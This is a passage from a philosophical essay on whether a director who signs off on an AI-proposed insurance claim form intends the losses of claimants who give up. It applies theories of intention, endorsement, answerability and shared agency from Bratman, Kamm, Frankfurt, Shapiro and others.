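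Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, discusses a general puzzle that makes this criticism more precise. People who deliberate well consider an option together with all its foreseen effects, so they seem to decide on the whole package. If deciding on something involves intending it, they intend the side effects too. Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz avoid this conclusion by denying that people decide on the whole package. Rozeboom objects that decisions are supposed to be the conclusions of deliberation, and the deliberation was about the package. Bratman instead denied that people intend everything they decide on. Rozeboom prefers this solution too, but gives a different account of how decisions and intentions are related.

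Harman's solution looks unpromising for someone who signs approvals, because the director plainly did decide on the package. The director would do better to argue that one can decide on a package without intending everything in it, which seems right. If the forecast had included busier phone lines, nobody would conclude from the signature that the director intended them.

The critic can reply that busy phone lines contribute nothing, whereas the plan saves money only because claimants give up. That makes their giving up a means to the net saving of 3 million. But the director in A wants cleaner files, not the saving, and the form would produce those even if every claimant completed it. So claimants giving up can be a means in the plan as the system drew it up and a side effect in the plan as the director sees it.

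This defence works only if the company would be willing to run the form at a loss. If it wouldn't, the company will keep the form only as long as enough people give up, so the director will get cleaner files only if they do. A director who knows this is depending on the harm, and it is much less clear that the harm is still a side effect.

Even here, the director could draw on Kamm's work to deny intending the lost claims. In Kamm's example, you want to give a party for your friends, but not if you have to clean up alone. You expect that they will feel indebted to you and help. You then give the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted. For Kamm, this is a third relation to an effect, different from intending it and from merely foreseeing it. The director might likewise sign because the lost claims will cover the cost of the form, but not in order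 to make anyone lose a claim.

Kamm applies the idea to a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a side track that loops back towards them. One person is standing on the loop, and the trolley will stop only if it hits that person. You would not divert it if it were going to miss. Kamm argues that this doesn't mean you intend to hit the person, because, as in the party case, an effect can pass that test without being intended. Liao reports that Kamm then argues that someone who diverts the trolley doesn't meet Bratman's three conditions.

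The same conditions give a reasonable answer about the director. The director relies on the harm without intending it if they would do nothing to keep the number of dropouts up and would welcome a helpline as long as another budget covered the cost of the form. Someone can sign a plan without intending every means in it. But relying on a harm is much worse than merely expecting it, and the comparison with the party makes the director look better than they should. Your friends lose half an hour to the washing-up after an evening they enjoyed, while the claimants lose money the company owes them and get nothing in return.

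### What exactly does the director in B intend?

The director in B might also deny intending the losses by saying, "I needed claim volume to fall, but I didn't need anyone to lose money."

Defenders of the doctrine of double effect call this the problem of closeness. In Bratman's version of the bomber cases, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, the terror bomber attacks a school. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber only needs the victims to seem dead until the war is over. So perhaps the terror bomber intends only that the children seem dead, and their actual deaths are a side effect, as civilian deaths are for the tactical bomber.

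*Plans and their Accomplishment*, by Alexander Pruss, states the problem generally. When an action seems wrong because it uses something evil as a means, one can often explain it by supposing that the agent intended only something close to the evil. In one example, a magnate instructs a gunman to break into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees. The gunman kills the zookeeper, then protests that he intended to kill a mammal and that it made no difference to him that this one was human. Few jurors would accept this defense. Like the claims director, the gunman is carrying out somebody else's plan, which is perhaps why he thinks to interpret his instructions so narrowly.

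The director in B might say, then, that they intended the company to keep 4 million but didn't intend the claimants to go without it. This is less convincing than the bomber's excuse, because one can imagine the children coming back to life, whereas keeping money the company owes the claimants is the same as not paying them. The director therefore intends the company not to pay, but doesn't intend the hardship that follows, such as a missed rent payment, since they would have no objection if a charity made up the claimants' loss.

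The director can't borrow the gunman's excuse and say that it made no difference whether the claimants were entitled to the money, because almost all the savings depend on their entitlement. When someone with a bad claim gives up, the insurer saves only the trouble of refusing it. The 4 million comes from people the insurer would otherwise have paid because it owed them the money.

The problem of closeness is therefore less serious in B than in the case of the bombers, though the director still doesn't intend the missed rent payments. Some defenders of double effect think this doesn't matter much. For them, it is enough that an agent deliberately involves people in a plan in a way that serves the agent's purpose, knowing this will harm them.

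### A test with numbers

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give a way to calculate whether an agent intends an outcome. They start with what the agent believes each option will lead to and how much the agent values each result. They then suppose that the outcome will happen whatever the agent does. If some alternative is now at least as good as the action the agent chose, the agent intended the outcome, because it was what made the action worth choosing.

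*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related test. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the insurance money anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

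An agent that only maximizes savings, whether an AI system or the director in B, can add up the forecast amounts. With the form, the company gains 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 million, and without it 0. For the director in A, the numbers represent how much the director cares about each result, not money. Suppose this director values cleaner files at 3, counts the cost of the form as 1, and gives the dropouts no weight.

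| | Form | No form |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizing savings** | | |
| As forecast | 3 | 0 |
| If the 2,000 give up anyway | 3 | 4 |
| If the files get cleaner anyway | 3 | 1 |
| **Director in A** | | |
| As forecast | 2 | 0 |
| If the 2,000 give up anyway | 2 | 0 |
| If the files get cleaner anyway | 2 | 3 |

If the 2,000 were going to give up anyway, an agent that maximizes savings would no longer choose the form. It would save the 4 million without the form, which would cost 2 million and bring in only 1 million more. So the agent was aiming at the dropouts. The director in A would still sign, by the same margin as before, and therefore only foresaw the dropouts. This director would stop wanting the form if the files were going to get cleaner anyway.

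In the third row, the savings maximizer would still want the form if the files were going to get cleaner anyway, so by this test the cleaner files are a welcome side effect. They would still be a side effect if the company announced the form to the public as a way to get cleaner files.

Testing outcomes one at a time can miss what a director with mixed motives intends. Suppose that a director values cleaner files at 3 and the savings from dropouts at 4, and counts the downside of signing as 1, so signing is worth 6. Not signing would be worth 4 if the dropouts were going to happen anyway, and 3 if the files were going to get cleaner anyway. The director would still sign in either case, so the test wrongly implies that the director intends neither outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this problem in the case of a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and would have planted it for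 either one. Their solution is to consider outcomes together. If both the cleaner files and the dropouts were going to happen anyway, not signing would be worth 7 and the director would not sign, so the director intends both. They also require that the set of outcomes contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects such as busier phone lines.

These results follow a simple rule, at least for people who just add up benefits and subtract costs. If someone signs because the combined benefits exceed the cost, they fail to intend the dropouts only if the cleaner files alone are worth more to them than the form costs and the savings from the dropouts alone are not. In the forecast, the cleaner files are worth 1 and the form costs 2, so anyone who signs based on those figures intends the dropouts, whatever they tell themselves. The director in A avoids intending them only by valuing clean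 files far above the forecast's figure and not caring much about the money.

Under the test, a director who merely relies on the dropouts to pay for the form does not intend them to give up. Suppose that this director values cleaner files at 1, counts running the form at a deficit as a loss of 2, and has no use for any surplus. If nobody gave up, signing would be worth −1, so the director would refuse. But if people were going to give up anyway, signing would be worth 1 and refusing 0, so the director would still sign. This result matches Kamm's view of such cases, because the test depends on what the agent would do if the outcome were certain, not on what they would do if it were impossible. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model of the loop case, however, the person who diverts the trolley does intend to hit the one on the track.

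Whether an agent who intends to hit someone also intends to kill them depends on how one sets up the model. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent intends only the hit if being hit and dying are separate variables, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a single variable suits an agent who cannot even imagine hitting the person without killing them. This is the problem of closeness again, and the calculation does not solve it, because someone still has to decide whether "the company keeps the money" and "the claimants don't get it" are one variable or two.

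The test's result can also depend on which alternatives one considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who saves one person instead of two because saving two would ruin a new pair of shoes. Compared with doing nothing, this agent intends only to save a life, but compared with saving two, the agent also intends to protect the shoes. Suppose the director in A could have added the helpline at a cost of 0.5 and chose not to. Compared with having no form, the director intends only to get cleaner files, but compared with having both the form and the helpline, the director also intends to save the 0.5. The lost claims are still a side effect under the test, but the second comparison shows how little the director was willing to do to prevent them. Peet (2023) argues in *Contrastive Intentions* that to intend something is always to intend it rather than some alternative.

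Ward and colleagues correct two features of the earlier definition. Under that definition, an agent intends to bring about only the best outcome it thinks possible. If a savings maximizer thought that either 1,500 or 2,500 people might give up, it would intend the 2,500, and if only 1,500 did, it would not have intended that result. The earlier definition also allows agents to intend outcomes they cannot influence. Under the newer one, an agent intentionally causes only what it believes its decision affects, which in variant D excludes the claimants who gave up before the director approved the form.

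### Where the numbers come from

The calculation for the director in A depends on a figure of 3 that nobody has measured. Any director who wanted to avoid the charge could claim to value clean files highly enough to make the calculation favor them. It would help test that claim to know whether the director has ever spent 2 million on cleaner files before, and whether they asked if a cheaper form would do. A director who never mentioned the state of the files until the proposal arrived probably doesn't value them at three times the cost of the form.

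Ward and colleagues also give a version of their test that doesn't require knowing the agent's values, in which one makes the outcome certain and observes whether the agent changes its behaviour. This assumes that the agent adapts almost perfectly to changes in its situation and that the observer understands the situation as the agent does. One result from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, was hard to interpret. They asked the model to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, this change means that the model had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. But the added sentence may have led the model to recognise what the text was about, or to give more weight to avoiding harm.

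Questioning a director has the same drawback. "Would you still have signed if those people had been going to give up anyway?" is a good question, but anyone who hears it will realize what the questioner suspects. The company also can't test the answer by experiment, because the director signs only once.

The test's treatment of indifference is harder to accept. The director in A passes because he or she gives the claimants' loss no weight. Suppose that another director minds the loss and gives it a weight of −1. Signing is then worth 1 and refusing 0. If the claimants were going to give up anyway, signing would still be worth 1 and refusing would be worth −1. This director also signs in both cases, and so doesn't intend the loss either. If the weight were −3, the director would refuse to sign in the first place. The test therefore treats a director who doesn't care at all the same as one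 who cares a little, although most people would think worse of the first.

This is an objection to the test only if lack of intent is supposed to excuse people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't assume that it does, and they measure blameworthiness separately. Their measure is how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative would have been a heavy burden on the agent. Signing the form makes the loss nearly certain, and refusing would have been very little burden on the director in A, so this director scores close to the maximum of 1. The director in B does too, and the director in C may score no lower. For a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings that came with it, they would use the probabilities the doctor should have had.

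## Whether endorsing a decision makes it one's own

Suppose the director in B signs to get the savings because a bonus depends on them, but hates working that way. By the tests so far, this director intends claimants to give up. The director might still protest that the motive came from the bonus scheme and was never really theirs. Philosophers have debated for half a century when such a protest is justified or, as Scanlon puts it in *Reasons and Passions*, when an action or mental state "belongs" to a person. Many answers involve some kind of endorsement. If endorsing a motive can make it one's own, perhaps endorsing a decision can too, even when an AI system worked it out.

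### Wanting to be moved by a motive

Much of the modern discussion goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982). People want things such as money or a drink, but they also have wants about their wants. Frankfurt says someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, which is more than wanting to have the desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand the patients, without wanting to take any.

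Frankfurt compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants to take it but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that his craving moved him against his will. The wanton addict may be clever about getting the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt holds that this addict has made his craving his own, even though he can't control it, and may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

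The director who hates the bonus scheme is a little like the unwilling addict, except that the director could have refused to sign. A director who approves whatever improves the quarterly figures, and never wonders whether to care about those figures, is more like the wanton. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) says that if we take ourselves seriously, we are not prepared to accept ourselves "just as we come".

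Gary Watson raised what became the standard objection, that a second-order volition is only one more desire, so it is unclear why it should settle where the person stands. Someone could be a wanton about second-order desires too, and adding a third order would only move the problem up. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection, writing that when a person commits themselves decisively to a desire, they have decided that no further question about it remains. Watson replied that the commitment would then be settling the matter, rather than the order of the desire.

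Frankfurt later gave a different answer in "The Faintest Passion". A person identifies with a desire if they want it to move them and are satisfied with that, meaning they have no inclination to change how things stand in their mind. This stops the regress because satisfaction isn't a further attitude that would itself need endorsing. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, agrees that this solves the regress but finds satisfaction too weak a criterion for being a person. James Stacey Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, thinks it is a mistake to make identification depend on the person's attitudes to their own desires at all. Satisfaction might seem too weak because a director on the sixtieth approval of the day may have no inclination to change anything simply because they are exhausted.

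### Values and policies

Watson's own account relies on the difference between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into the opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would defend, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good life. He holds that people act freely when their values motivate them. If the squash player gave in and swung, the blow would be intentional but would not come from the player's values.

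Knowing what a person wants isn't enough to tell whether they value it or merely want it. Someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may be reluctant to divorce even when they see no reason to stay married. Similarly, a director who has spent twenty years in claims departments could be reluctant to pay claims, but might not defend that reluctance on reflection.

Bratman takes a third approach. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), he proposes that identifying with a desire means deciding to treat it as giving one a reason, and then doing so in one's reasoning, planning and action. In later work he gives the main role to policies, which are general intentions about what to count as a reason and how much weight to give it. Policies can settle questions that a person's values leave open. A director may value both low premiums and generous claim payments,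 and still need a policy about which matters more when they conflict.

This account makes the director's claim in A easier to check. "I signed only for the cleaner files" suggests a policy of giving no weight to money saved when claimants give up. If the director later counts similar savings in favour of another proposal, the director has either changed that policy or never had it.

### From one's own motives to someone else's plan

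All these accounts are about motives a person already has. According to Frankfurt, people can want a desire to move them to act only if they already have that desire. The claims director had no desire for the form until the system proposed it, so the signature cannot be a way of siding with an existing desire for it.

Frankfurt mentions a possible exception in a footnote. Someone might admire another person so much that they want to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what it is. A director in C who has great faith in the system would be similar, except that the system may not have desires. But admiring someone does not give you their aims, so this director wants the company to do whatever the system recommends and still has no attitude toward the 2,000 claimants.

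Watson's account is easier to extend. He points out that people usually begin by asking which course of action is worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires to act on, and that they often come to value options they had never wanted. A director who judges the form worth introducing, and signs for that reason, has made it their own course of action, as anyone does when they adopt someone else's good idea. Similarly, a minister who believes in a bill can't disown it on the grounds that civil servants wrote it.

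The planner's share in the decision also does not have to reduce the director's. Frankfurt imagines that someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and says that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment, each unaware of the other. Each is fully but not solely responsible for the light going on.

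So signing can make a decision one's own, but only if the person signs because they judge the decision worth making. Even then, a person can own a decision without intending everything that results from it. The director in A may endorse the form wholeheartedly, defend it to the board, and still regard the lost claims as a drawback, since endorsing the form doesn't give the director a new aim.

A director can also intend a loss without endorsing the motive for signing, as the one who hates the bonus scheme does. Endorsement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for intention, though it affects what we think of the person. We might call a director weak for acting on a motive they despise, or ruthless if they are proud of it.

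### Endorsing, accepting and not objecting

People who let a decision go ahead may have different attitudes to it. Someone who endorses it takes a stand in its favour. Someone who accepts it for practical purposes relies on it in their own work, for instance by hiring staff to process the forms, whether or not they think the decision is good. (Accepting a plan as one's part in a joint action is a related idea that belongs with shared intention.) Someone who merely doesn't object doesn't stop the decision, and need not do anything else.

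Endorsing a decision, accepting it and not objecting to it can look the same until something goes wrong. If a journalist asks about the form, a director who endorses it will explain why it is a good idea. One who has only accepted it may reply that it is company policy, keep using it, and drop it without regret if the board changes its mind. One who never objected may not know what the form is.

A rubber stamp falls between accepting and not objecting. The director in C does more than stay silent, because signing commits them to running whatever is in the file, but this is a minimal kind of acceptance. They can't be endorsing the form itself, because nobody can take a stand in favour of a proposal without knowing what it is. But they may endorse the practice of relying on the system. In Bratman's terms, they might have a policy of treating its recommendations as reason enough to sign. If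 so, the reliance is the director's own, and it is fair to ask what they based it on. If the director was only trying to clear the queue, they didn't endorse the reliance either.

The director's rubber stamp in C does not count as endorsement under Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction, even though the director feels no resistance to the form. Satisfaction is about a person's own desires, and Frankfurt requires it to come from some understanding of them. The director feels no resistance only because they have not read the form.

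Organizations can widen or narrow the difference between accepting a proposal and not objecting to it. If the insurer changed its rules so that proposals took effect unless the director objected within ten days, a director on holiday would count as having approved many proposals without reading them. Walton argues that acceptance should be an act rather than the absence of an objection, and gives the example of "YOLO mode", developers' name for a setting in AI coding tools that accepts whatever the tool proposes.

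### Approving what has already happened

In variant D, the form is in use before the director approves it. Suppose it came into use in January and the director signs at the end of March. By then, about 500 claimants have given up and the company has kept about 1 million that it owes them.

According to causal theories of action, of which Donald Davidson's is the best known, a person acts for a reason only if that reason is a cause of the act. The company introduced the form in January, and the director approved it in March, so the director's approval, however warm, can't be why the company introduced it.

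Frankfurt's willing addict makes a craving his own although he did not choose it. He wants the craving to move him at the time he takes the drug, so it moves him both because he is addicted and because he wants it to. His case therefore does not show that endorsing an act afterward makes it one's own. If he came to love his addiction on Friday, it would not follow that he took the previous Monday's dose willingly.

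The case is more complicated if the staff introduced the form in January because they expected the director to sign. The director may have helped to create that expectation by signing everything for years. If so, the director would share responsibility for the first 500 losses because of that record rather than the signature in March. This would be true even if the director unexpectedly refused to sign.

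Later approval still keeps the form in use, so it is one of the causes of the losses from April on. The 500 earlier losses may not be final, because the company could write to these claimants, who have stopped asking for their money, and reopen their files. If the director considers this and decides against it to keep the million, the director now intends that they stay unpaid. This is a new decision about old claims, so it requires no backward causation.

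Approval can also reveal what a director thinks of earlier decisions. A director who says "I would have done exactly the same" may deserve criticism for that attitude, even without having done anything to the first 500 people. Agency law can give an approval retroactive legal effect, but this doesn't change what the director intended when the decisions were made.

### Taking responsibility at will

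Perhaps a signatory can make an outcome their own more directly, by declaring that they take responsibility for it. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) proposes something like this for military robots that choose their own ends but cannot suffer. Punishing such a robot would be pointless, and it would be unfair to blame a human who did not control what it did. This leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a serious wrong for which nobody can be held responsible.

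Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check". As a condition of holding office, a general or president would agree in advance to take the blame, or the praise, for whatever the robots do. They accept that this agreement may be the only connection between the commander and a particular killing. They say people make this connection rather than discover it, just as they make the connection between the word "chair" and chairs. The arrangement would be scapegoating without consent, but they regard it as a kind of vouching if the commander gives informed consent. A ship's captain already takes responsibility for the officers in a similar way. If no commander is willing to sign, the military has a good reason not to deploy the robots. Champagne and Tonkens do not recommend deploying them in any case.

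Consent does not put a commander at fault. Blaming a commander who took every reasonable care is a mistake, whatever they agreed to, and a careless commander deserves blame even without having agreed to anything.

Kiener (2025) defends a more modest idea, strict moral answerability. Someone who becomes answerable for a harm owes the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology and some effort to keep it from happening again, but does not thereby deserve blame. Kiener also defends the view that taking responsibility is a normative power, which means that people can change their duties by saying so, as they do when they promise. The case for such a power resembles a common defence of promising. If you promise to help me move house, I gain some control over what you owe me, since I can hold you to it or let you off. Similarly, someone harmed by an AI system may want an explanation as a right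 rather than a favour, and may want to decide whether to insist on it.

Only people who had some part in developing or using the system can take responsibility in this way, because the claimants might reasonably feel insulted if a stranger claimed responsibility for the insurer's form. David Enoch (2012) similarly thinks people can take responsibility for things on the edge of their agency, such as a death that a lorry driver causes without fault, but not for the movements of the planets.

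The idea is most useful when the signatory did nothing wrong. Suppose the forecast had been that nobody would give up, and a careful director had checked it and found no reason to doubt it. When 2,000 people give up anyway, that director could still write to them, explain what happened, and reopen their claims. A new director who took over the department after the form came in could do the same.

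One objection is that this produces answerability without intention. When the director says "I take responsibility", that does not change what anyone was aiming at in January. The explanation may also be hollow, because a director who had no part in introducing the form can report how it came about but had no reasons of their own to give.

A defender can reply that strict answerability does not depend on intention. Parents apologize when their toddler breaks a neighbour's vase, though nobody thinks they wanted it broken. Champagne and Tonkens likewise deny that a person must have caused an act to be responsible for it. They add that commanders who have accepted responsibility in advance will work harder to make sure the robots behave properly. An answerable director also has a reason to find out who chose the form and why, which may reveal someone else's intention.

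These are good reasons to want people to take responsibility, but relying on them means accepting the objection. A director's apology is not evidence that the director intended the harm, and treating it as a confession would discourage future apologies. People also might not volunteer to take responsibility, though an employer could make answerability part of the job.

### The approver who never judged the terms

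In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that harm from AI usually leaves too many responsible parties rather than none. Walton agrees that there are often plenty of people to name, but thinks something else may be missing. In his main example, a firm buys a system that learns from the firm's past hiring and ranks applicants by how likely they are to be a "high performer". A recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm knows who signed each decision. But no one at the firm or the vendor decided that the firm should look for this kind of performance in this particular hire. The vendor took the standard from the data, the firm took it from the vendor, and the recruiter took it from the system's rankings.

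Walton calls the missing element authorship. It requires someone to exercise judgment about what the system is for, what counts as a good output, how to check it, whether to act on it, and what goes out under their name. Walton argues that being ready to defend a standard is not enough, because people can defend standards they merely received. Walton is objecting to Zeiser (2024), who wants decision-makers to be in a position to endorse the value judgments a system relies on.

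He contrasts the recruiter with a physician who uses AI to draft the notes of a consultation, corrects them against what happened, and signs them. Neither the firm nor the physician invented the standards they use. But the firm only bought a product that happened to contain a standard, while the physician joined a profession and adopted the standards for medical records that it had worked out and stands behind.

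This is a problem for endorsement theories too, because a sincere endorsement can depend on terms that somebody else set. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a conditioned society, might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires, and admits that his own account faces the same difficulty.

An essay by Charles Taylor in Watson's collection helps show how this could happen to the claims director. Someone who overeats can think about it in terms of cholesterol and weight, and compare options only by how much each has to recommend it. They can also think about what sort of person to be, in which case some options are unworthy, however much they want them. The forecast makes it easy to think in the first way. It leaves out whether an insurer should profit from not paying its debts, which is a question of the second kind.

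Walton accepts the objections that hardly anyone chooses their standards from scratch and that offices were full of unexamined standards long before AI. A person can still author a standard they absorbed from their culture, as long as they confront it as a choice and answer for it. AI has mainly made skipping that step easier and less noticeable. It remains unclear how much confronting is enough, for example whether it counts if a director pauses for ten seconds over the word "savings", feels uneasy, and moves on.

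Authorship in this sense is also different from intention. The director in B may never have questioned the heading "savings", and so may not have authored the terms of the decision. That director still intends claimants to give up. Another director might cross out the 4 million, reasoning that the company has no right to count it, and then sign only to get the cleaner files. This director has judged the terms and foresees the loss without intending it.

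Walton warns that when nobody has authored a decision, the blame tends to fall on the most junior person who approved it, and that this can amount to scapegoating. That seems right about the recruiter, who didn't choose the system and may not have been able to change it. But a claims director has the authority to send a forecast back and ask why money the company owes appears under savings, so a director who says "I never thought about it" is closer to admitting fault than to offering a defence.

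## Whether the signatory shares an intention with others

To introduce the form, the director needs other people to draw up the procedure, send the form out, answer the phones and close the files of claimants who never reply. So a director who personally aims only at cleaner files may still belong to a group that together intends something worse.

Doing the same thing at the same time isn't enough for people to share an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an example of John Searle's in which people scattered across a park all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing in the park might make exactly the same movements, but only the dancers would be doing something together. Most philosophers think the difference lies in what the people intend, though they disagree about how. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025)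 says one of the first things to decide is whether a single intention can belong to several people at once, as a parent can belong to several siblings.

### What Bratman requires

Bratman does without such an intention. On his account, a shared intention consists of individual intentions that fit together in the right way. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, explains the account using two people who cook dinner. They share an intention to cook it if three things are true:

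1. Each intends that they cook dinner.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both people's intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
3. All this is common knowledge between them.

Subplans are the more detailed plans each person has for carrying out the main one, and they mesh if they can all succeed together. The second condition excludes cases where one person forces or tricks the other into contributing. If I seize your hands and chop the vegetables with them, I may get what I intended, but you haven't cooked with me. If you mean to add water to the pan and I secretly fill your measuring cup with wine, you help to cook a dinner you hadn't planned.

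Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, adds that the parties must respond to each other as they go along, and that each person's intention must depend on the other's. For example, if you give up our trip to Boston, I give it up too. He offers his conditions as sufficient for a shared intention and leaves open whether they are necessary. So a director who doesn't meet one of them may still share an intention, but Bratman's account gives us no reason to think so.

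People can share an intention even if they have different reasons for it. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable. Similarly, the director in A and a finance director who wants the form for the savings could share an intention to introduce it. That would not be enough for them to share an intention to make claimants give up.

### The director and the AI system

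Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can intend anything. Suppose this one can, and that it intends for itself and the director to save money by making claimants give up.

The director in A then fails the first condition. The director intends to introduce the form but, unlike the system, doesn't intend for anyone to give up. Their subplans would also clash if someone proposed a helpline, because the director would welcome it and it would ruin the system's plan.

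The director in B meets the first condition, and the subplans mesh, since a helpline would defeat both plans. It is less clear that the system's plan works by way of the director's intention. If the dropouts had been hidden under "reduced claim volume" in the forecast, and the director had signed without understanding it, the plan would have worked just as well. With a plan that needs only a signature, the system uses the director much as I used your hands in the kitchen. The comparison is less apt in the claims-form case, where the dropouts are stated openly in the forecast, but the director could still have signed without reading it.

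The third condition is a bigger obstacle. The signature in B looks the same as the one in A, so a system that received only the approval could not determine whether the director wanted the savings or the cleaner files. The two intentions don't depend on each other either. If the company switched the system off the next morning, the director in B would still go ahead.

So a signature alone isn't enough for B to meet all the conditions. It might be enough if it came at the end of a longer exchange. For example, the director might complain that too many people would finish a short form, the system might lengthen it, and the director might then ask for a tighter deadline. Anyone who had that exchange with a human consultant would share an intention with the consultant. With an AI system, the same conclusion depends on assuming that the system has intentions.

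### The director and the staff

The staff can have intentions, but the director has authority over them. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) covers only small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else. Its examples include two people singing a duet, but not an orchestra with a conductor.

Shapiro argues that the account can also cover authority, with small changes. He imagines friends who sail from New York to Nova Scotia and appoint one of themselves captain because they couldn't coordinate in storms on their last trip. The captain still needs everyone's plans to mesh, since it would be disastrous if she planned to dock in Maine while the crew planned to dock in Nova Scotia. Unlike the crew, she can make the plans mesh by giving orders, which the crew intend to adopt as their own subplans.

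In A, the director and the operations manager who runs the claims office can share an intention to introduce the form. Each intends that they do it, each relies on the other, they agree on a timetable, and both know all this. They can share this intention even if the manager only wants to please the director. They don't share an intention to make claimants give up, because the director doesn't have one, and this would be true even if the manager had read the forecast and was looking forward to the savings.

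In B, the director has that intention but may be alone in having it. Suppose a conscientious clerk spends twenty minutes on the phone with every claimant who gets stuck, until the form is complete. In A this clerk is doing the job well, but in B the clerk is ruining the director's plan, and the director can't easily stop this without explaining why. If the director asks the manager to keep the phones short-staffed, and the manager understands the reason and agrees, the two of them can meet all of Bratman's conditions. To share the intention, the director has to let somebody else know about it. People at work often do this in writing, which may leave evidence that helps the claimants.

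### Staff who don't care whether it works

Shapiro's main criticism is that large enterprises also rely on staff who do what their job requires without caring whether the enterprise succeeds. He calls these people alienated and argues that they can act together without sharing any intention.

In Shapiro's example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as they are told. He tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that he doesn't care, because he will get his money anyway. Someone who intended that the two of them paint the house would respond in some way, such as by picking up the brush or telling Abel. Baker does nothing, so he never had that intention. But if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, Shapiro thinks the two of them will have intentionally painted the house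 together.

The result would be different if Abel paid only for a finished house. Baker and Charlie would then each have to care whether the other did his part, however much they disliked Abel. Similarly, a bonus for meeting a savings target could give clerks an intention they would otherwise lack.

The size of an organization raises a further difficulty. The philosopher David Velleman asked how I can intend that *we* do something when it is partly up to you. Bratman answers that I can if I'm confident that my intention will lead you to intend it too. Shapiro replies that this fails in a company where most employees have never heard of one another. A clerk who logs returned forms can't suppose that everyone else's intention depends on hers.

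Shapiro therefore replaces the shared intention with a shared plan. A group shares a plan if someone designed it, at least in part, so that the members could do something together by following it, and if most of them accept it. They act together if they also intentionally do their parts, resolve conflicts peacefully and openly, and know all this about one another, and if the thing gets done as a result. Accepting a plan means committing to do one's own part and to let the others do theirs. People can accept a plan without wanting it to succeed. They can also accept it without knowing everything in it, as long as they could find out the parts that concern them and the people they are likely to deal with.

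On Shapiro's account, nobody has to intend the joint result. He imagines asking his children to pick up their toys, without expecting his request to settle whether they will. Each child does so to please him, and secretly hopes the other won't. He thinks they have still cleaned the room together, because they followed a plan he made for them. An AI planner fits this account more easily than it fits Bratman's conditions. Shapiro had human planners in mind, but if the planner need not intend the result, a system that draws up a plan and passes it on might serve as the planner.

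Bratman replies that the painters are a counterexample only if his conditions are meant to be necessary. One might also doubt that Baker and Charlie painted the house *together*, rather than each doing a job for Abel. Even so, an account that fits duets and dinners may be of little use for understanding a claims office with sixty clerks, so Shapiro's alternative is worth applying.

The director in A accepts the plan and so takes part in it with the staff. What the plan is for depends on who could have known what. If the clerks have never seen the forecast and could not get it, they share only a plan to run the form. The people with access to the forecast, including the director, may share a larger plan to save money by running a form that many claimants won't complete. On Shapiro's account, the director may be taking part in a joint effort to save money at the claimants' expense without intending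 that any claimant lose money, like a driver who takes robbers to a bank for a flat fee and doesn't care how much they get.

The driver is plainly involved in the robbery, but Shapiro would say that the driver does not share the robbers' intention.

### Whether a rubber stamp accepts the plan

Shapiro allows that people can accept their part in a plan by intending to do whatever it turns out to require, so his idea of acceptance covers most rubber-stamp approvals. The director in C intends to let the staff carry out whatever is in the file, and could find out what that is by opening it. That is enough for acceptance, even though the director has no attitude toward the dropouts.

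But someone can approve a plan without accepting it. Shapiro points out that when a bank manager stamps a loan application "Approved", the stamp takes effect whatever the manager intended. This is useful in an organization because nobody has to guess what the manager was thinking. It also means that a stamp doesn't prove acceptance. Suppose the claims director signs the form thinking it is the new canteen contract. The insurer's rules may treat the form as approved, but the director hasn't accepted any plan about claims. A director who signs the form and then privately tells the staff to ignore it hasn't accepted the plan either.

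Suppose a director signs a plan, and the operations manager phones the next day to ask whether to go ahead. A director who answers "If I signed it, yes" has accepted the plan, whether or not they read it. One who answers "Not until I've looked at it" has either withdrawn their acceptance or never really accepted the plan. If nobody phones, there may be no way to know which answer the director would have given.

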